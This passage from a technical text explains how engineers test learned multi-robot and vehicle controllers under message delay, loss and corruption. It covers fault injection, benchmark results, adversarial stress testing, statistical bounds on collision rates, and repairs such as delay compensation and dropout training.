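The fallback in the distributed Simplex design chooses its action from the neighbours' current states. This works when the learned controller makes a mistake and the data are good. But if a timeout triggers the switch, those data are missing, and the fallback has no better basis for a decision than the controller it replaced.

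A fallback for lost communication should therefore need only the agent's own sensors and instructions stored before the flight. The corridor drones can brake to a stop knowing only their own speed. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, but each could have a reserved circle that no other aircraft's circle crosses. In the F-16 tests, the first stored sequence was of this type, with every aircraft flying in clockwise circles. The aircraft must also reach their circles safely, so they would need reserved routes too.

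The fallback manoeuvre has to be safe when all agents perform it together, because interference can cut off the whole team at once. It must also be safe when only some perform it, because an agent with working links may keep flying normally around others that have stopped. Agents should return to the learned controller only after several fresh messages have arrived from each nearby neighbour and the barrier values again leave a margin. Otherwise, a single message during a loss burst could set a drone moving again when it would have to stop half a second later.

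## Testing with injected delays, losses and stale data

The code for timeouts, fallbacks and shields can have bugs, and the proofs behind them rely on a reference model that can be wrong. Fault injection tests everything together by delaying or dropping messages while the trained networks run with the software they will be deployed with.

### A faulty channel between sender and receiver

In simulation, the tester puts a small program on each link to intercept every message and deliver, delay or drop it. The program should run before the receiver's message-handling code, so that the test can also expose errors in that code, such as an old message overwriting a newer one. Each direction of a link needs its own program, because messages may get through in only one direction.

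The test has five steps:

1. Run the team with a perfect channel from many random starting states.
2. Run it from the same starting states with no messages at all.
3. Add one fault and raise its severity in stages, from zero to beyond the worst value in the network logs.
4. Do the same for each of the other faults.
5. Combine the faults that are likely to occur together.

Throughout, the simulator logs the true state and each agent's believed state, meaning the positions, speeds and message ages its controller used. Comparing the two helps explain a collision. If drone A had the correct position for B, A's network chose a bad action despite accurate information, and a better radio would not have helped. If A's estimate of B's position was 2 m off because the message was 0.4 seconds old, delay is the likely cause. The log should also record the faults the channel actually produced, since the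 network emulator that Bouazizi examined could be set to lose messages and still lose none.

Using the same starting states makes comparisons more precise. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares two policies by counting the scenarios in which only one of them succeeds. A tester can similarly run one policy with and without a fault, and count the episodes that end in a collision only when the fault is present. Without this pairing, small differences take many runs to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

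The runs without messages show whether the task needs communication. If the team does equally well without messages, good performance at 80% message loss does not show that the controller copes well with lost messages. If the team does worse with faulty messages than with none, the controller is relying on information it should ignore.

Faults need to be tested in combination because their effects on message age add up. Suppose agents send ten messages a second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a message can be 0.4 seconds old just before the next one arrives. Three losses in a row on a link without delay have the same effect. If both faults occur together, the age can reach 0.7 seconds, so a controller could pass each separate test and fail the combined one. Testing every combination is impractical, because six faults with 11 severity levels each give about 1.8 million.

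Collisions alone are a poor measure of a test's outcome, because a team that stops moving never collides. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing controllers whose internals are secret, counts an episode as a failure if the controller exceeds a safety limit or misses its goal. For a safety claim, it is better to report the two kinds of failure separately, along with the smallest distance between agents, which shows how close they came to colliding.

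### Why average loss and average delay are poor settings

Two networks with the same average loss can have gaps between messages of very different lengths, as in the earlier burst-loss example. Renda, Resta and Santi, in *IEEE 802.11p VANets*, measured the gaps between radio messages exchanged by cars. The gaps followed a power law, so dangerously long ones were relatively frequent, and these tended to occur close together. Martelli, in *A Measurement-based Study of Beaconing Performance in IEEE 802.11p Vehicular Networks*, reports that long gaps come in batches even when the average delivery rate is fairly high, and that this rate is only loosely related to gap length.

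Both studies recommend the Gilbert–Elliott burst model as a very accurate description of the measurements, although gaps that follow a power law may include more long silences than the model predicts.

The choice of loss model can change the result of a test. Bursts reduced the benefit of sending every message twice in *AgentComm-Bench*, and its navigation task shows by how much. At an average loss of 40%, agents reached the following shares of their waypoints:

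| Loss pattern | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 55.0% | 86.1% |
| In bursts | 58.3% | 68.3% |

A test with independent losses would show a gain of 31 percentage points from the second copy, but the gain is only 10 points when losses come in bursts.

Average delay can be just as misleading. Suppose two networks both have an average delay of 0.1 seconds. One delivers every message after 0.1 seconds, while the other delivers 90% of messages after 0.04 seconds and 10% after 0.64 seconds. If the slow messages are scattered, newer ones overtake them and the delays have little effect. If six or more slow messages are sent in a row, at ten messages a second, the latest position received can be 0.74 seconds old. Two corridor drones at full speed come 7.4 m closer in that time.

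A test can match a real network's delivery rate but still drop different messages from those the network would lose. *NS3Learn* (2026), a radio model for testing connected vehicles, therefore assigns a cause to every loss. The receiving radio may have been transmitting when the message arrived, other transmissions may have interfered, or the receiver may have been overloaded. The cause matters because an overloaded receiver can lose messages from many neighbours at once, and overload is most likely when many vehicles are nearby.

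A tester should vary the message age and the length of loss bursts directly. If the safety claim covers ages up to δ, the test should include messages of age δ on all links, on only one link, and in only one direction of a link. Ages above δ are also worth testing, because they show whether the fallback controller takes over in time.

### Six faults and three tasks in AgentComm-Bench

*AgentComm-Bench* is a set of simulated tests for cooperating robots under six communication faults. Each fault has 11 levels of severity, with 30 episodes per level. Four agents share a grid of 20 by 20 cells and carry out three tasks:

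- In navigation, a coordinator sends each agent three waypoints, one after another. The score is the share of waypoints that the team reaches in 50 steps.
- In search, the coordinator sends each agent to four zones in turn. An agent finds a target only by entering its cell, and the score is the share of 20 hidden targets that the team finds.
- In perception, each agent detects objects in its own quarter of the view, and the agents merge their detections into one map. The score, F1, is high only if the map contains most of the real objects and few false ones.

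The benchmark compares five hand-written communication strategies. Agents send nothing, send everything, send compressed messages, send only when they have enough new information, or send two copies of everything and give older messages less weight. With perfect communication, the four strategies that send messages score the same.

The next table gives results at the highest severity for agents that send everything once. The benchmark does not list the navigation score for conflicting evidence, but its average over all six faults implies a score of about 49%.

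| Fault | Range tested | Navigation | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Latency | fixed delay of 0 to 500 ms | 65.8% | 95.8% |
| Packet loss | 0 to 80%, independent | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Bandwidth collapse | 0 to 100% less capacity | 3.6% | 95.8% |
| Asynchronous updates | random offset of up to 0 to 10 steps | 52.2% | 95.8% |
| Stale memory | 0 to 20 steps without an update | 2.5% | 14.0% |
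| Conflicting sensor evidence | 0 to 40% of observations corrupted | about 49% | 14.0% |
| No messages sent | – | 3.6% | 95.8% |

Every fault harms navigation, because agents get their destinations from messages and wander at random without them. The harm from old information depends on its form. A latency of 500 ms makes messages 10 to 15 steps old and lowers the score by about a third, because agents head for outdated waypoints. With stale memory, the score collapses at about eight steps, when agents lose their assignments altogether.

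Perception shows the opposite pattern. The agents merge their maps by taking the highest value in each cell, so a missing message does no harm but a false detection always gets through. Giving old messages less weight made no difference, since the maximum ignores the weights. The score of 14.0% is what a map with every cell marked as occupied would get if 30 of the 400 cells contained objects, so the faults seem to have filled the whole map. With stale memory this had already happened at four steps, so the test reveals little about milder cases.

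Stale memory hurt search most, cutting the share of targets found from 26.8% to about 8.7%. Agents that sent no messages found 20.7%, so the team would have done better by ignoring its messages. *AgentComm-Bench* recommends a "circuit breaker", similar to a message-age timeout, that stops an agent from using messages when the channel becomes too poor.

Sending two copies raised the navigation score from 10.0% to 21.9% at 80% loss, and from 52.2% to 69.7% with asynchronous updates, but it also doubled the amount of data sent. When both strategies had to send the same number of bits, each copy could describe only half the grid, and the score fell to 34.2% even without faults.

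#### What the simulations support about real robots

None of the three scores counts collisions. The agents have no momentum, so the simulations can't show how much delay a moving drone could tolerate. In the navigation task, an agent needs messages to learn its own goal, whereas a real drone usually knows its goal and needs messages to learn where the others are. A rate of message loss that ruins the navigation task might be harmless to such a drone, or might cause a collision while the drone still reaches its goal.

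The benchmark has no trained controllers and no teams larger than four. Doubling the number of messages causes no congestion in the benchmark, whereas in Agarwal and colleagues' queue model, sending too often makes information older.

The results support the general point that the most harmful fault depends on how the agents use their messages, so passing a test with one fault is weak evidence that a controller will tolerate the others. All 29,700 runs of the benchmark take about three and a half minutes on one processor core, so the same procedure is useful for finding mistakes in a new test before moving to a slower, more realistic simulator.

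*AgentComm-Bench* recommends reporting, at a minimum, results with 20% and 50% loss, with 100 and 300 ms of latency, and with one further fault that suits the task. Tests used to support a safety claim should also include loss bursts and count collisions.

### Errors chosen by a trained adversary

Random faults often occur when they can do no harm, for example when the nearest neighbour is far away. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to choose more damaging errors. In their simulation, four connected cars merge from a motorway and a ramp into one lane, and each car observes up to four neighbours.

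When a fault occurs, the simulator randomly picks one car and one of its neighbours. The adversary receives the observations of all four cars and the identity of the chosen pair. It then chooses how far to shift the neighbour's apparent position and speed, within fixed limits. Its reward is the negative of the cars' total reward. The cars gain reward for merging quickly and keeping a suitable speed, and lose it for collisions.

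Shi and colleagues first trained three kinds of policy with random errors. They then froze each policy and trained an adversary against it:

| Policy | Collisions, random errors | Collisions, adversary | Steps to merge, random errors | Steps to merge, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.2% | 18.4% | 17.39 | 18.45 |
| Modified training | 14.4% | 10.6% | 17.55 | 18.90 |
| Modified training with error detection | 12.9% | 13.3% | 17.54 | 18.86 |

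The adversary lowered the cars' reward in all three cases, but collisions became less frequent for two of the policies. Shi and colleagues explain that the adversary can reduce the reward by delaying the cars as well as by making them collide. In one example, the adversary made a neighbouring car seem further ahead and faster than it was, and the cars collided two steps later. In another, it made the neighbour seem closer and slower, so the car behind braked, the others braked in turn, and all the cars merged late but safely.

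The lower collision rates are therefore no evidence that the policies are safe against the worst errors. A safety test should reward its adversary for causing collisions or bringing agents close together, and not for slowing them down.

The task was also difficult without any faults. Shi and colleagues required large gaps between cars and varied their starting speeds, and a standard policy trained and tested without errors had collisions in 11.3% of episodes. With a baseline that high, a change of a few percentage points is hard to interpret.

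The injected errors do not closely resemble late messages either. In a later experiment, where the adversary and the cars were trained together, the adversary's position errors averaged 9.1 m and could point in any direction, whereas a late message reports a place where the neighbour really was. A test of a claim about delay should instead let the adversary choose which messages to hold back or drop, within the delay bound and the permitted number of losses. Any collision it causes this way disproves a worst-case safety claim for those limits.

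### Messages switched off for up to 95% of the time

*Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) tests how a learned controller performs when messages stop. Each agent observes only its nearest neighbour and learns about the others through messages. At every step, its network plans a short sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the first. If no messages arrive, the agent continues from its previous plan, which it can adjust using its own sensors.

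The researchers trained the controller on four agents without any dropouts. In the test, they switched off all communication for a set share of each episode's time steps, up to 95%. They gave the agents no advance signal of this. They ran 50 episodes for each setting.

In tests without injected faults, agents succeeded more often when they exchanged messages. In teams of four, 97% of agents with messages reached their goals without a collision. With a version of the controller that had no communication, 31% did and 69% collided. In teams of eight, the success rates were 92% with messages and 52% without.

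In Koirala and Campbell's example flights, all four agents reached their goals with communication off 75% of the time, but only one did at 95%. Across the 50 episodes, success declined gradually as communication was off for more of the time. The paper plots these success rates but does not list them, so they cannot support a precise safety claim.

The share of silent steps also doesn't show how long each silence lasted. If silent steps are scattered at random, an average of three fall between one message and the next when 75% of steps are silent, and 19 when 95% are. If they form a single block, the agent gets no messages for most of the episode. The length matters because a previous plan might still work after three silent steps but be useless after 30.

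The test omits two of the most dangerous conditions. All agents lose contact at the same moment, so there is never a case where agent A receives messages from agent B while B receives nothing. Every message that arrives is also current, so the result covers interruptions but not delay.

### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, even thousands of random tests may miss them. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find a likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds an error a to that vehicle's apparent position at every step. The search receives these rewards:

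- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of the error, so likely errors earn more than unlikely ones
- 0 at the end of an episode with a collision
- −α − c·d at the end of an episode without one, where d is the smallest distance to the other vehicle and α and c are positive constants

The last reward guides the search before it has found any collision, because a near miss costs less than a wide one.

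The truck never collided in 2,000 episodes with random errors. After 1,000 training episodes, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further episodes, but these collisions were very similar and required unlikely errors. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, produced only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied and far more probable. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine, so Warner and colleagues attribute only five to the planner.

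None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would collide on the road, since the search deliberately seeks out bad luck.

#### Three aircraft with conflicting instructions

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to several agents at once, using a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Each aircraft's system sends messages to the others so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. The search controlled the pilots' random manoeuvres to look for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

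In 100 simulated encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. Some arose because the systems coordinate in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting instructions from its two neighbours normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting instructions and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

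The simulated sensors had no noise and the failure did not depend on any late message, so fault injection alone might have missed it. A test with only two aircraft would also have missed it. Every encounter began with three aircraft heading for the same point, so the 25 near collisions do not amount to a 25% risk.

To search for failures caused by communication, a tester can have the algorithm control the losses and delays instead of controlling the pilots. If the Gilbert–Elliott model supplies the probabilities, the algorithm would favour the most likely loss pattern that leads to a collision. Such a pattern may exist even if the algorithm doesn't find one.

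#### Choosing where to start

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a way to look for dangerous starting states before running any episode. The method works for agents whose networks estimate the future reward of each action. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same total from a given state. If one estimates 100 and another estimates 20, their estimates may rest on incompatible predictions of what the team will do, so the method selects that state for testing.

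The method exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone in most of the configurations tested, across four simulated environments. Gross and colleagues define a failure as an unusually low total reward, so the result does not show that the method finds more collisions. The method also examines only the first moment of an episode, so it can miss disagreements that develop later, such as those that arise when messages stop halfway through a flight.

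#### Turning a biased search into an estimate

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test, then corrects for this when estimating the collision rate. If an episode x has probability p(x) in the reference model and q(x) in the test, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of the episodes with a collision, divided by the total number of episodes.

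Suppose a long loss burst occurs in one flight in 1,000, and the tester makes it occur in half of 1,000 test episodes. Each episode with a burst has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of those 500 episodes end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 episodes on average to see one collision.

The estimate assumes that the tester has identified the right danger. The 500 episodes without a burst produced no collisions, but at 95% confidence the collision rate in ordinary flight could still be as high as 0.6%, 60 times the estimate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, notes that choosing q is difficult and describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts q over several rounds of testing. The review also cautions that neither importance sampling nor stress testing provides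 a guarantee, because both may miss some scenarios.

### How many clean episodes are enough

If the true collision rate is p per episode, the probability of n independent episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, a completely clean test would have had less than a 5% chance.

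| Episodes without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

To support a collision rate below 1%, a test needs 299 episodes if there are no collisions and 473 if there is one. The general formula is the Clopper–Pearson bound. GS and colleagues use it because it is valid for any number of episodes, whereas the usual normal approximation is unreliable when failures are very rare.

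Running 30,000 episodes without a collision is far from enough to show that a controller meets aviation targets. If each episode lasts 60 seconds, the total is 500 hours, which supports a claim of fewer than about 0.006 collisions per hour. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets a target of less than one collision involving several drones per billion hours. Showing that a controller meets this target by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a collision.

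#### The bound covers only the faults in the test

The probabilistic bound holds only for the distributions used in the test. If the loss pattern, starting positions or number of agents differ in real use, the collision rate could be much higher.

GS and colleagues compute a separate bound for each level of noise, which shows the level at which a controller stops being acceptable. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With six faults at ten levels each, there are 60 bounds, and about three could be too low. To be 95% confident in all 60 at once, the tester can allow each bound a 0.05/60 chance of error. Supporting a rate below 1% then takes 706 clean episodes per setting instead of 299.

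#### The episodes must be independent

GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode and fully reset the simulator between episodes. Reusing a few starting layouts can make a test look much stronger than it is. In the extreme case where the layout alone determines whether agents collide, 299 collision-free episodes from ten random layouts provide only as much evidence as ten episodes, and the upper bound on the collision probability is 26%.

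Agents in the same episode are not independent either, because they share a scene and one agent's mistake can affect all the others. The 50 episodes per setting in the dropout study contain 200 agents. If none had collided, treating the agents as 200 independent trials would give a bound of 1.5%, but the bound justified by 50 episodes is 5.8%. *Physical AI* points out that trials with physical robots can also be related through a shared set-up, the same operator or continuous operation.

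#### Choosing the best of several policies

Engineers often train a policy several times with different random seeds and keep the best one. Suppose six policies each collide in 3% of episodes, and each runs through 100 test episodes. A given policy has a 4.8% chance of finishing all 100 without a collision, but there is a 25% chance that at least one of the six will. An engineer who keeps that policy and reports, with 95% confidence, that its collision rate is below 3% would be wrong.

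Shi and colleagues chose the best of six training runs for one of their comparisons. Against the adversary produced by the same kind of training, the chosen policy collided in 6.8% of episodes, compared with an average of 12.5% across all six runs. The difference may be partly due to a better policy and partly due to luck, and only new episodes could separate the two.

It is best to choose a policy using one set of episodes and test it on another. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* does this with fresh scenarios, and also adjusts its bounds for the number of policies that reach the final test. If running new episodes is impractical, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error probability by the number of candidates. With six policies, supporting a failure rate below 1% then takes 477 episodes without a failure for each policy.

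## Changing a controller that fails the tests

The test logs help engineers choose a repair. If agents collided because they had the wrong positions for their neighbours, estimating those positions better may be enough. If the positions were right and the networks still produced unsafe actions, engineers have to change the networks. They can also make the team less sensitive to any single message, or remove the messages. Each repair invalidates some of the evidence already gathered, and none can help drones that are too close to stop when the first message arrives.

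### Estimating the present from old messages

The simplest estimate needs no learning: the sender includes its speed in the message, and the receiver assumes that the speed has not changed. For a corridor drone at full speed, a position that is δ = 0.4 seconds old can be 2 m wrong. If acceleration is limited to a = 4 m/s², the estimate reduces the maximum error to aδ²/2 = 0.32 m. Doubling the delay to 0.8 seconds raises that maximum to 1.28 m.

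More complicated movements need a better model. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* learns one and places it in front of a finished controller, which needs no retraining. The model is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, and it predicts how much a neighbour's state x will change in one step:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = x̂ₜ + GRU(x̂ₜ, hₜ)

A Kalman filter then combines the prediction with each new measurement z, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In one dimension, if the prediction has variance P and the measurement has variance R, the new estimate is

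x̂ + K(z − x̂),  K = P / (P + R)

Suppose the model predicts that a neighbour is 10 m away, with a variance of 0.09, and a message reports 10.4 m, with a variance of 0.03. K is then 0.75, so the new estimate is 10.3 m.

When a message arrives that is τ steps old, the filter works in three steps:

1. It predicts from its last saved estimate to the time of the measurement.
2. It corrects this prediction with the measurement and saves the result.
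3. It predicts τ steps further, to the present, and gives that estimate to the controller.

If no message arrives, the filter predicts further ahead from the saved estimate. The next correction also starts from that estimate, so errors from a long prediction do not carry over.

The researchers tested the filter on six simulated tasks. It helped most with a two-legged walking robot, which failed at even the smallest delays without the filter but kept walking over a much wider range of delays with it. A Kalman filter with a simple hand-written motion model failed on this task, though it did as well as the learned filter at moving a shared object. On two tasks with small teams, the learned filter did about as well as *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, which requires training the controller with delays. The GRU had trained only on data without delay, and the tests included fixed delays of six and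 12 steps. Compensating for a six-step delay took about 0.007 seconds. The paper plots the gains but doesn't give the figures, and its comparisons vary delay and noise but not the rate of message loss.

The GRU's predictions were worst on the two tasks with small teams, partly because the network cannot predict what a neighbour intends to do. The same difficulty arises in collision avoidance. The filter's variance does not bound the error, because the calculation assumes that uncertainty grows the same way in every situation.

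*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herald, a module that predicts the content of missing messages and estimates how far the controller can rely on each prediction. In simulated StarCraft battles, teams using Herald that lost 90% of their messages kept 92.1% of the win rate they had with perfect communication. If losses are independent, a run of lost messages at that rate lasts ten steps on average.

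Herald's training includes episodes in which it is already running, so it learns from the consequences of its own mistakes. When no messages are lost or manipulated, Herald passes them all on unchanged, so the results of earlier tests with a perfect channel still apply to the repaired team. The tests that the team failed have to be repeated.

### Training with faults

*Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) introduced an early way to prepare a network for missing messages. For each training example, the algorithm zeroes each neighbour's whole message with probability p, but always keeps the agent's own observation. After training, the agent uses every message that arrives and multiplies the weights on the message inputs by 1 − p, because the network receives more messages than in training.

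In tests with teams of six and eight agents chasing targets on a grid, message dropout rates between 0.2 and 0.5 during training gave similar results, with the best around 0.2 to 0.3. When half of the links were broken, agents trained with dropout caught more targets than those trained with every message or with none. When all links were broken, the agents trained without messages did best.

The agents collect their training data with all messages delivered, and the algorithm removes messages only when it updates the network. The data therefore include none of the states that a team reaches after acting for several steps without messages. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) makes the training harder by having a trained adversary block the channels the team depends on most.

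#### A model of which links are bad

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses a model of the network, called a prior, to label each link during training as good (ι = 1) or bad (ι = 0). The label can depend on the distance between the agents, for example. The algorithm then changes the reward:

r̃ = r + Σ [α ι I(m; a) − β (1 − ι) I(m; a)]

The sum covers all links, and α and β are positive constants. I(m; a) is the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action, which measures how strongly the two are related. Agents thus receive more reward when their actions depend on good messages and less when their actions depend on bad ones. The method treats a late message as a bad one and does not model its age.

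In the main tests, the prior was random dropout at a rate of 0.2, while the test losses depended on distance or came from a Markov chain, so the loss patterns were new to the agents. One task was to chase a moving target for 25 steps. The average rewards were:

| Training | 3 agents, no loss | 3 agents, heavy loss | 9 agents, no loss | 9 agents, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message delivered | 75.9 | 1.5 | 83.4 | 5.8 |
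| Dropout rate 0.2 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 77.7 | 21.0 |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Prior and changed reward | 134.7 | 138.0 | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 71.2 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Under heavy message loss, the most severe distance-based setting, the controller trained with every message performed very poorly, while the new method's performance did not drop. Plain dropout worked well with three agents but much less well with nine. A prior that matched the test conditions helped further, raising the reward from −127.6 to −98.0 under medium distance-based loss in a task where three agents spread out over three landmarks.

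The last row of the table is hard to explain. Losing messages should not affect agents that do not use them, yet their reward rose from 5.2 to 71.2. Either the tests differed in something besides the channel, or these agents did receive messages. All the training used a single random seed, so luck could account for some of the differences.

#### Weighing a message's gain against its delay

Gao and colleagues, whose formal model includes messages in transit, also trained controllers for late messages. They give each message a score:

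score = gain − λ × delay cost

The gain is the increase in expected future reward from having the message. The delay cost measures how much the receiver's choice of action would change if it had the sender's current information instead of the delayed message. λ sets the balance between the gain and the delay cost. An agent learns to predict the score and requests a message only if the prediction is positive. The sender adds a forecast of its next five observations so that the message is still useful when it arrives. In one set of tests, removing this forecast reduced performance more than removing any other component.

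The delays ranged from one to five steps and followed one of four distributions, from mostly short to mostly long. In one StarCraft battle, the win rate fell from 87.5% with the shortest delays to 63.3% with the longest. The win rate for the best of seven other methods fell from 63.3% to 49.2%.

Gao and colleagues also trained eight agents on the mostly short delays and tested them on the longer ones. In a task where the agents had to occupy landmarks, their reward fell from −1.70 to −1.93. Agents trained on the longest delays scored −1.89, so training on those delays made almost no difference.

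These delays were unusual for the agents but not new. By the paper's formula, about 0.9% of messages arrive four or five steps late in the mildest setting, and 76% do in the hardest. The test therefore shows that the controller tolerates a different mix of familiar delays, but it does not cover a delay of six steps or a message that never arrives.

### Voting over subsets of messages

Some messages arrive on time but are wrong because of a faulty sensor or an attacker. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy that uses only k randomly chosen messages at a time. When deployed, the agent runs this policy on every possible set of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are continuous.

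In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages. If C of these are corrupted and actions are continuous, the certificate requires more than half of the sets to be free of corrupted messages:

(N−1−C choose k) > ½ (N−1 choose k)

With ten agents and k = 2, there are 36 sets. Two bad links leave 21 clean sets, which is enough, but three leave 15, which is too few. With k = 1, the method tolerates four bad links out of nine, the most that any k allows, but each vote depends on a single message. For discrete actions and k = 2, two bad links can affect 15 votes, so the winning action needs at least 16 votes, which the agent can check at every step.

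In tests with nine and ten agents, two corrupted messages hardly changed the reward. With three corrupted messages, which is more than the certificate covers, the method still did better than undefended agents.

The certificate guarantees only that the action lies within the range of actions the policy might choose from clean messages. Sun and colleagues argue that if clean messages lead the policy to drive at 40 or 50 mph, then 45 is also safe. But if some sets of clean messages lead it to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the range includes flying straight into the obstacle.

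Voting also relies on several messages containing similar information. In collision avoidance, drone B may be the only agent that reports its position. With ten agents and k = 2, B's message is in only eight of the 36 sets, so the other 28 votes are cast without B's position unless the receiving drone can see B or another agent reports it. The certificate also doesn't cover interference that corrupts or delays every message at once.

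### Doing without messages

Removing messages between agents prevents failures caused by late messages, but it leaves the agents with less information to act on. Koirala and Campbell's comparison showed that this can make a team perform much worse when agents have to avoid each other. The corridor drones could not use this repair because their cameras show nothing.

*Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) describes a task that suits it better. Four agents patrol a network of up to 200 places, some of which need regular visits. The uncertainty about such a place grows until an agent arrives. Each agent remembers what it last saw at each place and uses a neural network to estimate the current uncertainty. A filter inspired by barrier functions then blocks moves to places whose estimated uncertainty is more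 than 10% below the highest.

| Controller | Average uncertainty | Longest time between visits, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with perfect knowledge | 1,128.1 | 276.7 |
| Learned, centralised | 2,356.7 | 322 |
| Learned, without messages | 1,736.3 | 1,176.6 |

The controller without messages had 53.9% more uncertainty than the rule with perfect knowledge, but 26.3% less than the centralised controller. However, Rogalski and Welikala define safety as not neglecting any place for too long, and by that measure the controller without messages was 3.7 times worse than the centralised one. Its neglect time of 1,176.6 steps is longer than a 500-step run, so it presumably spans several runs. The main result does not measure collisions. Agents lose some reward for being in the same place, and a variant that forbids this performed about as well.

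### Reward is weak evidence of safety

Most tests of these repairs do not count safety violations:

| Repair | Faults tested | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Decoupled Delay Compensation* | Delays, sensor noise | Reward |
| Herald | Lost and manipulated messages | Battles won |
| Message dropout | Half or all links broken | Targets caught |
| Communication-constrained priors | Losses from a Markov chain or by distance | Reward |
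| Gao and colleagues | Delays of one to five steps | Reward, battles won |
| Voting | Up to three corrupted messages | Reward |

Even when the reward includes a penalty for collisions, the total reward is a poor measure of how many occurred. Suppose each collision subtracts 2 points and every other part of the reward is also a penalty. An average score of −100 then means only that there were at most 50 collisions per episode on average. A repair that raises the score to −90 could still cause more collisions if agents reach their goals sooner. Higher reward under delay is some evidence that the agents are using their information better, so the repair is worth testing for safety.

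Two studies from 2026 report collisions. *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026) tested cars crossing a junction when position updates were up to 180 milliseconds late or up to 50% of them were lost. Messages about the cars' intentions still arrived normally. The cars took longer to cross, but the collision rate hardly changed.

The study reports the change in collisions as a multiple of the standard deviation between episodes, which can make a serious increase look small. If 1% of episodes normally end in a collision, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so an increase of 0.1 standard deviations would double the collision rate.

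*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) combines a network that predicts missing information with a safety filter. With 20% of messages lost, teams of 40 to 100 simulated robots had no collisions, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the policy's proposed actions. This is evidence that the policy is safe with the filter, but not that it is safe on its own.

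### Which evidence survives a repair

Replacing the estimator or network changes the closed loop, so proofs about the old loop no longer apply. Even if the controller's weights are unchanged, a new estimator gives the network different inputs. A shield's guarantee can still hold if the shield's own inputs and assumptions stay the same, because its proof covers any action the controller might propose.

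| Evidence | After a new estimator or network |
|---|---|
| Minimum radio range from braking distance and delay | Still valid if speeds, braking and delays are unchanged |
| Network logs | Still valid if the agents send the same messages equally often |
| Reachability proof | Repeat with the new component included |
| Decision-tree copy | Train it again and measure its agreement again |
| Barrier condition proved for the network's own actions | Prove it again |
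| Shield, or a proved barrier enforced by a filter | Still valid if its inputs and assumptions are unchanged |
| Collision rate from tests | Run new tests |

Repairing a controller can change a shield's inputs even when the shield itself stays the same. If the shield used to read timestamped positions and now reads the filter's estimates, its proof needs a bound on the estimation error. Agents that request only messages with a positive score may stop requesting the positions that the shield needs. Agents should therefore send those positions on a fixed schedule that the learned controller cannot change.

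The safety margin also has to include how much closer the drones get while the filter is computing. The learned filter took 0.007 seconds, and two corridor drones at full speed come 7 cm closer in that time.

A message-age timeout must keep checking the age of the original measurements. The filter produces a new estimate at every step, even when no messages arrive, so a timeout that checked the age of the estimates would never trigger.

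The episodes that exposed the failure are useful for checking that the repair works, but a new bound on the collision rate requires new episodes.

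## Building a safety case, with a vehicle platoon as the example

After a repair and a new round of tests, an engineer has several pieces of evidence, each with its own assumptions. A safety case connects them. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

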